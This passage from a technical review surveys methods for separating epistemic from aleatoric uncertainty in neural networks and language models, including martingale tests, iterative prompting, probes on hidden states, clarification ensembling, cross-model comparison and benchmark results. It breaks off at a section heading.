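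For measuring epistemic uncertainty, however, even a slight discount is a serious problem. With $\gamma=0.95$, the counts never add up to more than 20, so the learner reacts to each toss as if it had seen only about 20. It still satisfies the martingale property exactly, because the effects of simulated heads and tails cancel out on average. But each simulated toss moves the prediction 5% of the way toward its outcome, and the runs settle only when they have become all heads or all tails. If the learner starts from a long record of real tosses and simulates a thousand more, 92% of the variance would be classified as epistemic, compared with about 0.1% for a Bayesian learner that has seen a thousand real tosses.

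*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion weights, to a Bayesian learner over 100 tosses. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction. Those of the smaller models often moved too little, while those of the larger models often moved too far, ending up close to 0 or 1 when the Bayesian learner stayed well away from both. The smaller models could also give visibly different predictions depending on whether the tosses arrived one per message or all at once, which shouldn't affect a learner that uses only the tosses.

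Like Gupta and colleagues, they measured only the model's prediction for the next toss. That can show that the model updates by the wrong amount, but Samanta and colleagues note that it can't recover the model's whole posterior.

Kim, Lee and colleagues, including Fong, ran a closer successor to the 2024 test in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and OLMo 3 (7 billion) to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers in the prompt. In their example with Llama 3.1, the average prediction drifted over about the first five answers and then stabilized. Putting a few independently sampled answers ("seeds") into the prompt beforehand reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its own later ones.

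Stable predictions weren't necessarily good ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 on a set of common-sense questions, with the calibration error in percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78.0% | 10.7 |
| Long run of answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 12.7 |
| Long run, one seed | 74.0% | 15.2 |
| Long run, five seeds | 78.0% | 19.7 |
| After fine-tuning, five seeds | 77.0% | 6.7 |

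Without seeds, the model settled on beliefs that were much worse than its ordinary answers. The changed prompt may be partly responsible, but the stable state was still not the belief the researchers wanted to measure. Five seeds restored the accuracy but gave the highest calibration error in the table. On the other two question sets, five seeds gave a lower calibration error than none. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't guarantee calibration. They also note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

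The spread of these answers is also hard to interpret. Each question has one right answer, so a Bayesian learner that took its first simulated answer as true would keep repeating it. But the prompt's example of the format showed a mix of letters. Although Kim and colleagues report that the models used the example only for the layout, a model that took it as a request for varied answers could still make ignorance look like randomness. The fine-tuning has a similar weakness, because a model can make its early and late predictions match by ignoring its own answers.

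### Transformers trained on exchangeable data

The method is more likely to work with a network trained only on exchangeable sequences. Ye and Namkoong trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on examples from random linear relationships. They then used predictive resampling to estimate the coefficients of a new relationship, for which they could also compute the exact posterior.

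| Examples per training sequence | KL divergence from the exact posterior, one input variable | KL divergence, eight input variables |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.083 | 6.187 |
| 32 | 0.025 | 0.499 |
| 128 | 0.023 | 0.187 |

The implicit posterior was close to the exact one when the training sequences were long. It was far off with eight variables and short sequences, even though the data was perfectly exchangeable and came from a simple formula. Exchangeable training data therefore helps, but the network also needs enough examples to learn how to update.

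In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the simulated futures lead to better decisions. Their transformers chose between two slot machines with noisy payouts. In one version, Thompson sampling used a single simulated payout from each machine, which mixes the noise with ignorance about the machine's average. In the other, it used the average of a long simulated run, which removes most of the noise. Using the long runs reduced the lost reward by up to 60%.

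They also let a transformer choose which examples to have labelled, in a problem where some labels were noisier than others. With long runs, it needed as few as a tenth as many labels to reach the same performance. This is good evidence that the method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when the training data suits it.

Designing a network to ignore the order of its data doesn't guarantee the martingale property. In a counterexample from Mittal and colleagues, a predictor gives tails a probability of 1/3 on each of the first two coin tosses, then a probability equal to the share of heads so far on the third. The order of the first two tosses makes no difference, but the average probability of tails jumps from 1/3 to 2/3 on the third. In their experiments, a design that ignored order also did about 10% worse than a standard transformer on sequences longer than those in training.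 Ye and Namkoong had found large gains from a special design, though they compared it with versions of GPT-2.

Some networks can't generate the data that the method needs. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) considers transformers that learn to choose actions from examples. It explains that researchers can't test the martingale property directly on one standard design and introduces two variants that can generate their own continuations.

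### How close is close enough?

No trained network will satisfy the martingale property exactly, so how much deviation is acceptable depends on the decision. Falck and colleagues describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the company only wants the expected success rate, a drift that is small compared with its threshold for success is harmless.

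Deciding whether the other 50 patients are worth the cost requires the epistemic part, which is much more sensitive to small errors. With $n$ observations, Falck and colleagues would accept errors in the covariance only if they are well below $1/n$. After 25 successes in 50 patients, a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would raise its prediction from 0.500 to 0.509 after one simulated success. The estimated epistemic uncertainty would be zero if a model stayed at 0.500, and twice the right amount if it went to 0.519. An error of one percentage point in a single prediction would barely affect the log-loss, so ordinary evaluations would miss it.

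Rougher agreement may be enough to rank cases, such as finding the questions on which a human's answer would teach the model most. After four observations in the coin example, the correct change is from 0.667 to 0.714, so an error of one percentage point still leaves the estimate within about a quarter of the correct value. The method therefore tolerates errors best when the model has seen little data, which is also when a querying imitator most needs to ask.

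A few hundred simulated futures would not be enough for the cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues, because they would almost never include the very unlikely models that the imitator takes into account.

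## Can prompts, hidden states or a second model show what a language model does not know?

In 2024, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed *iterative prompting*, which measures epistemic uncertainty by how a language model's answers change when its earlier answers are included in the prompt. It needs only short runs of answers, not pairs of human answers or hundreds of simulated futures.

### Asking again with an earlier answer in the prompt

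Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the method. The model answers a question, its answer goes into the prompt, and the model answers again. The method groups answers with the same meaning and measures the mutual information between successive answers:

$$I(Y_1;Y_2)=\sum_{y_1,y_2}P(y_1)\,P(y_2\mid y_1)\log\frac{P(y_2\mid y_1)}{P(y_2)}.$$

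Here $P(y_2)$ is the probability of the later answer averaged over all the earlier ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If showing it an answer changes nothing, every logarithm is $\log 1 = 0$, and so is the mutual information. If the answer shown always rises to 0.9, the mutual information is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.368\text{ nats}.$$

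| Probability of repeating the answer shown | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 |

An ensemble whose members predict 0.9 and 0.1 also gives 0.368 nats, but the match is a coincidence, since such an ensemble would raise the probability of the answer shown only to 0.82.

In the bottom row of the table, a model that avoids the answer shown gets the same score as one that repeats it. A model could easily avoid its earlier answer to the restaurant question, because it may take the repeated question as a request for a different suggestion. A network trained on pairs of human answers would give a negative epistemic variance in this case, which at least shows that something is wrong, but mutual information can't be negative and so can't reveal the problem.

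### Does a model repeat an answer only when it is ignorant?

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the method assumes that a model ignores earlier answers when its uncertainty is aleatoric. If the model always repeats the answer shown, the mutual information equals the entropy of the first answer, so the method reproduces semantic entropy. A question answered with ten restaurants and one answered with ten guessed birth dates then both get 2.30 nats. If the model always ignores the answer shown, both get zero. The method can separate the two questions only if the model copies the answer shown more often for one than for the other.

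There is evidence that language models can err by relying on a prompt too much or too little. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models accepted new information from a prompt even when it contradicted what they had learned, and larger models did so more readily. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) notes that models often stick to what they have learned when a text in the prompt contradicts it, and that they sometimes make up answers to match a user's expectations.

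When a model gives in to a suggestion that contradicts what it knows, its score here suffers little, because the suggestions are the model's own answers. The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the first answer, which is only 0.06 nats for a model that says "Paris" 99% of the time. But the same limit applies to a model that states a common misconception 99% of the time, so iterative prompting can't detect confident errors.

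Iterative prompting has performed poorly in tests. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured how well several scores predict which of Qwen3-14B's answers are wrong, using a *prediction rejection ratio* that is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting all the wrong ones first. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, iterative prompting scored 0.204 and semantic entropy 0.641. On AmbigQA, where many questions are ambiguous, they scored 0.014 and 0.421. Ten sampled answers per question are few for estimating how pairs of answers depend on each other, so noise may explain part of the gap. But iterative prompting was designed for questions with several right answers, and it did worse on AmbigQA, which has more of them.

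Sharma and David applied the method to code, counting two programs as the same answer if a check of limited depth found no input on which they behave differently. They call the correlation between uncertainty and correctness strong in their abstract and weak in their list of contributions. Programming tasks usually specify one correct behaviour, so they can't show whether the method separates a model's ignorance from variety among valid answers.

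### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz and colleagues tested such methods on ordinary text. Nobody knows the true answer distribution for such text, so they used a larger model as a substitute for it. If a small model was uncertain about the next token and the large model was confident, they labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. This might happen after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation. If both models were uncertain, as they might be after "Vänern is", which has many correct continuations, they labeled the uncertainty "aleatoric-like".

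They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the small model's hidden states (the values in its internal layers) and predict the label without access to the large model. They mainly used Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data was collected. This matters because a large model that had memorised a passage would be confident about every word, including words that nobody could have predicted.

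A probe could get good results by exploiting simple patterns, so the researchers added several controls:

- They used only tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated overall.
- They used equal numbers of both labels, and balanced them again for each preceding token, since a full stop, for example, usually makes the next word hard to predict.
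- They tested probes trained on Wikipedia on code, question-and-answer forums and parliamentary proceedings, without further training.

The table below gives results for linear probes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen epistemic token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen aleatoric-like one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Small and large model | Text | AUC, probe | AUC, small model's entropy |
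|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Code | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Code | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Code | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Ahdritz and colleagues summarise these results as an AUC above 0.9 on Wikipedia and above 0.8 on code, but only some of the pairs reach those figures. Even so, the probes clearly detect something that the small model's output doesn't show. A probe that read only the embedding of the preceding token had an AUC of 0.54. On Pythia, however, a first-layer probe could already distinguish the two kinds of token, so fairly shallow cues in the wording may account for part of the accuracy.

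The task was also easier than real use because the researchers had kept only tokens for which the large model's entropy was close to zero or close to the small model's. With the other tokens included, the AUC on Wikipedia fell to between 0.80 and 0.85. They also tried to predict the large model's entropy on text with its natural mix of tokens, where confident predictions by the large model are rare. When their best-fitting predictor put the large model's entropy below 1 bit, it was right 70% of the time, but it found only 14% of such tokens. A system that used this predictor to decide when to consult the larger model would miss most of the cases where the larger model could help.

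A deeper weakness, which Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, is that the larger model standing in for the truth can itself be uncertain or wrong. If both models are uncertain about someone's birth date, the label is aleatoric-like, although only one date is correct. If the larger model confidently repeats a misconception, the small model's uncertainty is labelled epistemic, although the larger model's answer is false. A probe trained on these labels therefore learns to predict what a particular larger model has learned. That is useful for deciding when to consult the larger model, but much less useful for identifying what no model has learned.

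The researchers also tried to build a test with known labels from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Asking who wrote a book should produce only epistemic uncertainty, while asking for a book by a given author should produce mostly aleatoric uncertainty. They could not write varied enough prompts or get the models to respond as expected, and they left this for future work.

### Copying as a test without training

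Ahdritz and colleagues also tested the idea behind iterative prompting on single tokens, in what they call the *in-context learning test*. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, they build a prompt containing the original text, the candidate token, a document separator, and the original text again. The model then predicts the next token, and the score is the lowest entropy of these predictions across all the candidates. They treat the uncertainty as epistemic if the score is low, meaning that at least one candidate made the model confident.

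They showed in an artificial setting that a network can learn to copy selectively. They trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on questions whose first digit showed whether the answer was fixed or drawn at random each time. The prompt sometimes included the same question with an answer. After training, the model copied the supplied answer for fixed questions, even when it was wrong, and ignored it for random ones. But the training rewarded this behaviour, and the first digit identified the kind of question, a cue that ordinary text doesn't provide.

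With real models, the results were much weaker than those of the probes:

| Small and large model | AUC, in-context learning test | AUC, small model's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 30B and 65B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Pythia 410M and 12B | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The test failed on Pythia because these models tend to copy whatever is in the prompt. This is the clearest evidence here against the assumption that a model repeats an answer only when it doesn't know the correct one. The test also depended heavily on the separator between the two copies of the text. For LLaMA 7B and 30B, removing it lowered the AUC from 0.68 to 0.56, no better than entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that LLaMA and Pythia differ because their training data marked the boundaries between documents differently, but they did not confirm this.

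How readily a model copies therefore depends on formatting as well as on its knowledge. Anyone using copying to measure ignorance would have to check it on questions where the right behaviour is known, for each model and probably for each prompt format.

### Clarifying the question

Some uncertainty comes from the question, as when a user asks for the release date of the first Harry Potter film without naming a country. Sampling several answers may not reveal this uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often answer an underspecified question according to only one reading, so uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on questions the models answered wrongly.

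In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), Bairu Hou and colleagues proposed having a language model write several clarified versions of a question, answer each one, and average the predictions. The entropy of the average splits into two parts, as it does for an ensemble of networks, but the labels are reversed. Disagreement between the predictions for the clarified versions counts as aleatoric, because it comes from the question. The uncertainty that remains after clarification counts as epistemic.

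Suppose there are two equally likely countries with different release dates, and the model considers only these two dates:

| What the model does | Probability of the earlier date, by country | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both dates | 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Is fairly sure of both | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| Can't match dates to countries | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
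| Gives the earlier date for both | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly in the top row. The question is just as ambiguous in the other rows, but the aleatoric estimate shrinks because the model has learned less. In the bottom row, the model is wrong about one country, yet both uncertainty estimates are zero.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, call this problem epistemic leakage. Leakage can also inflate the estimate, since a model may answer differently when a question is only reworded. They tested for it by keeping the clarifications fixed and replacing the answering model with a smaller one from the same family. The questions' ambiguity hadn't changed, but the AUC for detecting ambiguous questions on AmbigQA fell by up to 4.2 points.

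One method estimates aleatoric uncertainty without using answers. A model writes clarifications of the question, groups those with the same meaning, and, in one version, estimates how likely each reading is. The aleatoric estimate is the entropy of these readings. Across three datasets, the version that estimates likelihoods had an average AUC of 63.3 (out of 100), compared with 60.9 for the best method that used answers. It also used far fewer output tokens on AmbigQA, 157 per question compared with 645 for clarification ensembling.

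The new estimate was significantly less correlated with the epistemic estimate in 62% of the settings tested, and significantly more correlated in none. Nahum and colleagues treat a correlation near zero as ideal, which is debatable because ambiguous questions might also tend to concern obscure subjects. An AUC of 63 is not far above chance, so a system that used such an estimate to decide when to ask the user would often be wrong.

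Clarification also fails when a question has several good answers without being ambiguous. If the restaurant question has one clear meaning and ten good answers, clarification ensembling would label all 2.30 nats epistemic. Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude such questions, and their method doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Other researchers have asked models to identify the source of their uncertainty. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models, especially weaker ones, tend to attribute their uncertainty to an ambiguous question when the documents they were given are missing information. Such a model would ask the user to rephrase the question when it should look for another document. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to infer the source from the sampled answers without changing the question.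 This can work only if whoever reads the answers knows something about the question.

### Comparing different models

A model that repeats the same wrong answer looks certain by every method that samples only from that model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare its answers with those of models from other companies. If $s$ is the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1, their epistemic term is

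$$U_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,s(\text{own},\text{own}')}_{\text{agreement with itself}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,s(\text{own},\text{other})}_{\text{agreement with other models}}.$$

Their aleatoric term is 1 minus the model's agreement with itself, and the total is the sum of the two.

They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, and compared two answers from each of the five with ten answers from one. On average, the total predicted errors better than the aleatoric term on every task. The largest gain in AUC was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The epistemic term was most useful when a model seemed most certain of its answer. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric term, the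 epistemic term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

This is good evidence that other models help detect confident errors, but it is not evidence that the two terms correctly separate ignorance from randomness. In the table below, two answers have similarity 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the sum of squared differences between the model's answer probabilities and those of the other models.

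| Question | The model's answers | Other models' answers | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotorasib's target | Always the same wrong protein | Always the right one | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Birth date | Ten dates, equally often | Always the right one, which is among the ten | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Restaurant | Ten, equally often | The same ten, equally often | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
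| Common misconception | Always the same wrong answer | The same wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two terms are identical for the birth date and the restaurant, although the model is ignorant only of the birth date. The formula leaves out how much the other models agree with each other. The squared difference includes this agreement and separates the two cases. Ahdritz and colleagues use the same information when they check whether the larger model is confident.

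Comparing models cannot detect a misconception they all share, as in the bottom row. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that their method underestimates epistemic uncertainty if all the models have similar training data. The method also worked less well on tasks such as summarisation, where different answers can all be good.

A second model has to answer the question itself to help show what the first model does not know. In *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) asked a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters to rate the difficulty of exam questions without answering them. Its ratings predicted other models' errors no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49.

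### Hidden states when the answer is in a given text

Many systems give a language model a document and ask questions about it. Bakman and colleagues developed a measure for this setting that needs neither repeated answers nor another model. They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from the true answer distribution to the model's prediction, and replace the unknown truth with the predictions the same model would make if it had the best possible instructions. They prove that this divergence is at most

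$$2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|,$$

where $h$ is the model's last hidden state, $h^*$ is the hidden state under the ideal instructions, and $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores.

Because $h^*$ is unknown, the method assumes that three features account for most of the difference: whether the model relies on the document, understands it, and is honest. To find the direction in the hidden states that corresponds to relying on the document, the method runs the model on the same answer with instructions to look at the document and then with instructions to use its own knowledge. It repeats this for many examples and extracts the main direction of the differences. For understanding, it compares runs with and without the correct answer added to the document. For honesty, it compares runs with instructions to be honest and runs with instructions to lie.

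They used 256 labelled examples to choose a layer for each feature and to fit three weights that predict whether an answer is correct. A new answer then needs only three extra dot products. The table gives prediction rejection ratios on questions about scientific papers (Qasper), Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) and stories (NarrativeQA):

| Model | Questions | Three features | Semantic entropy | Best other method |
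|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qasper | 0.649 | 0.427 | 0.599 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.666 | 0.476 | 0.535 |
| | NarrativeQA | 0.597 | 0.519 | 0.597 |
| Mistral 7B | Qasper | 0.597 | 0.516 | 0.549 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.542 | 0.421 | 0.532 |
| | NarrativeQA | 0.385 | 0.544 | 0.555 |

The method did well except when it was used with Mistral on stories. Bakman and colleagues attribute this failure to the length of the stories, about 13% of which were longer than Mistral can process.

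The theorem is only loosely connected to the final score. It concerns the distance to an ideal hidden state, while the score is a weighted sum of how active the three features are in the actual model, with weights chosen to predict errors. The individual features also performed inconsistently across models and datasets. Reliance on the document scored 0.607 with Mistral on Qasper but −0.169 with Llama on NarrativeQA, which is worse than rejecting answers at random. The method is therefore best seen as an efficient error detector. When the document contains one clear answer, most errors come from the model's limitations, so an error detector is a reasonable guide to epistemic uncertainty.

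Hidden states may also help identify ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states predicted with an AUC of 0.73 which AmbigQA questions were ambiguous, compared with about 0.54 for the usual uncertainty scores. On TriviaQA, where another language model supplied the ambiguity labels, hidden states had no advantage.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues then used predicted ambiguity to adjust uncertainty scores. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, this raised semantic entropy's prediction rejection ratio from 0.641 to 0.761. Using the ambiguity labels themselves raised it only to 0.671. They suggest that a predicted probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Their predictor, which they trained on uncertainty scores, may also have partly measured how difficult a question was for the model. The improvement would then come from better error detection and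 not from separating ambiguity from ignorance.

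## How accurate is the split when the true answer distribution is known?

A method can get better at detecting wrong answers without getting better at separating ignorance from ambiguity. To test the separation, researchers need cases where they know how random the answers are and how far the model's prediction is from the true distribution.

### What a fair test needs

True epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty must also vary independently across the test inputs. Suppose half the inputs have random outcomes and half have fixed ones, and the model's epistemic uncertainty is high for half of each group. A method that reported total uncertainty as both its epistemic and its aleatoric estimate would have a correlation of 0.71 with each true quantity, even though it doesn't separate them. If epistemic uncertainty is high for exactly the inputs with random outcomes, both correlations rise to 1.

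*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Each estimate should rise and fall with the quantity it targets (*consistency*), and it should not respond when only the other quantity changes (*orthogonality*). Total uncertainty, used as an estimate of either quantity, is consistent but not orthogonal.

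Researchers have used four sources of truth:

| Source | What researchers know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | The exact probabilities, and sometimes the ideal posterior | Real data may behave differently |
| Injected label noise | How much randomness they added | The noise usually follows a very simple rule |
| Many human labels per input | Roughly how people's answers vary | Labels are few, and ambiguous inputs are often also hard to learn |
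| Text statistics | How often each answer appears in a body of text | People may not answer in those proportions |

Injected noise is the easiest to control. But Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, object that randomly flipping labels imitates real ambiguity poorly, because a simple hand-coded addition to the network could capture this noise perfectly. Human labels are more realistic, but small samples can be misleading. If experts are evenly split over an image, four of them will all agree one time in eight, making the image look unambiguous.

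### Nineteen methods on photographs

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh ran the largest early comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They reimplemented nineteen methods and tested all of them on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods, such as ensembles, produce a distribution over predictions, from which the usual entropy formula can compute separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

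The two estimates ranked the images in nearly the same order. On ImageNet, their rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. Another way of splitting the uncertainty gave similar results, and so did adding epistemic uncertainty to the dataset artificially.

Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so networks learn less about the ambiguous ones. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part by correlating human disagreement about each photograph with the models' epistemic uncertainty. This correlation was at most 0.45, and they concluded that the formulas used to split the uncertainty caused the rest.

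That conclusion depends on how well the human labels measure ambiguity. For almost every method, the best score had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement, even though this test was about aleatoric uncertainty. The labels contain many ties, which limits the highest possible correlation, so the figure of 0.45 may understate how closely the true quantities are related.

Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between the ordinary network's uncertainty and the *Mahalanobis* score, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting damaged photographs and was unrelated to human disagreement. But the researchers had trained it on damage of the same severity as in the test, and its advantage disappeared with more severe damage. Detecting damage also isn't purely a test of epistemic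 uncertainty, because blur and noise can remove information from a photograph.

### How much of the correlation is real?

De Jong and colleagues prove that if the true quantities are correlated, good estimates of them must be correlated too. A high correlation alone therefore does not show that a method has failed.

Paplhám measured the true correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on datasets with several human labels per image. The aleatoric part was the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve against those labels, and the epistemic part was how far the network's expected loss exceeded that minimum. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation was 0.87, so the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 may mostly be real. On eight other image datasets, in areas such as microscopy and tree species, it was at most 0.62.

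Paplhám then tested whether two estimates help. Suppose a system may decline some images and must limit both its total error and its avoidable error on the rest. The best rule is to decline an image when a weighted sum of its true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too high, with weights that depend on the limits. A method with accurate estimates of both could follow this rule for any limits.

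On most datasets, ranking the images by total error or by avoidable error gave much the same order, so a single score was almost ideal and the test could not show whether separate estimates help. On the two datasets where the orders clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate, and it was still 40% and 28% as far from the ideal as a random order. This is direct evidence, though from only two datasets, that current methods gain little from the split.

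The same study found that the common substitutes for a known truth worked badly. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of the fourteen methods by how well they detected unfamiliar images was almost unrelated to their ranking by avoidable error, with correlations of 0.18 for images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. Ranking the methods by active learning performance also gave a correlation of 0.18. On the seven other image datasets large enough for this test, even using the true epistemic uncertainty to choose which images to label did about as well as choosing at random, or worse, because a large error on one unusual image doesn't mean that labelling it will improve predictions elsewhere.

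### Simulated data with an ideal posterior

In August 2026, Wizgall and colleagues published a comparison in which they could calculate the ideal posterior. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and replaced the outcomes with values from random functions plus noise. They combined the 13 datasets with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two ways of choosing the training data to make 312 tasks, and ran 17 methods ten times on each task.

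The methods' estimates had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.86 with the true aleatoric uncertainty, but only 0.16 to 0.69 with the true epistemic uncertainty. The two best methods were an approximate Gaussian process and a version of SNGP, a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer. An evidential network was among the worst. The ranking of methods was stable across the families of functions, although methods did somewhat better when the data matched their assumptions.

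All the methods tracked the variance of the ideal posterior better than their full epistemic uncertainty. For squared error, the full epistemic uncertainty is this variance plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the ideal one. If the variance is 0.01 and the model's prediction differs from the ideal one by 0.3, the epistemic uncertainty is $0.01+0.3^2=0.10$, and a method that captures only the variance misses 90% of it.

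Jiménez and colleagues had predicted this problem. Networks that share an error don't disagree about it, so the spread of their predictions doesn't show it. Calibrating the spread won't necessarily help. *Can we trust our models?* proves that when predictions are right on average across inputs with the same predicted spread, the spread can't be used to detect bias.

Wizgall and colleagues also compared the correlation between each method's two estimates with the correlation between the true quantities. A positive number in the right-hand columns means the estimates were too closely related.

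| Method | Correlation between the two estimates | Excess if epistemic means posterior variance | Excess if it includes the model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Boosted trees (one version) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

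Ensembles, Laplace and SNGP had about the right correlation for posterior variance, which is what most methods try to estimate. By this standard, the problem is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. But methods with little excess correlation did not necessarily give accurate estimates.

Like an epinet, a method that relies on a network's features can miss an unfamiliar input if its features resemble those of familiar inputs. *Spectral normalisation* constrains the network's layers, which helps to keep different inputs apart. It raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that use a single network's features, but made no difference to ensembles or dropout.

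These results cover only numerical predictions from tables of data, so they may not hold for image classifiers or language models.

### Changing one quantity at a time

With real data, researchers can vary the amount of training data or the label noise and see which uncertainty estimate changes. De Jong and colleagues retrained networks on 1% to 100% of a dataset, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In a separate experiment, they shuffled 0% to 100% of the labels, which should change mostly aleatoric uncertainty. They used two sets of small images, measurements of wines, and recordings of brain activity.

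An ensemble with the usual entropy split did best, though no method fully separated the two kinds of uncertainty. The ensemble's epistemic estimate fell with more data, as it should, and changed relatively little with label noise. However, its aleatoric estimate rose with more data when it should have stayed the same. Another common approach, which predicts a variance for the network's scores, did worse because its epistemic estimate rose strongly with label noise.

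An aleatoric estimate can correctly rise as data is added. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias starts with an aleatoric estimate of 0.5 nats. With more tosses, the estimate rises toward 0.693 if the coin is fair and falls toward zero if it has two heads. If the prior is right, the average estimate over many coins stays at 0.5. A rise in the average across a whole dataset therefore suggests that the networks' aleatoric estimates were too low when they had little data.

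On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate of an ensemble trained from scratch met both requirements, but its aleatoric estimate still failed on orthogonality. Fine-tuned networks behaved differently, which matters because most language models in use are fine-tuned.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found a similar problem with pretrained networks. They replaced mutual information with an approximation that divides the variance of each answer's probability by twice its mean and sums the results. For two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, the approximation gives 0.32 nats, while mutual information is 0.368. With Bayesian training of the whole network, the approximation was less sensitive than mutual information to added label noise, but both measures got much worse when training started from a pretrained network. Toure and Stephens conclude that the quality of the approximate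 posterior matters at least as much as the formula.

Christensen and colleagues used real disagreement instead of added noise, with three datasets of medical images in which four or five experts had outlined the same tumour, lung nodule or part of the eye. They trained 19 combinations of an aleatoric and an epistemic uncertainty method. In combinations without an ensemble, the choice of aleatoric method also affected how well the networks detected altered or unfamiliar scans, which would depend only on the epistemic method if the split were clean. Some epistemic estimates were tiny because the sampled networks made almost the same average prediction. Ensembles of five networks did best overall.

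### Language models and questions with several answers

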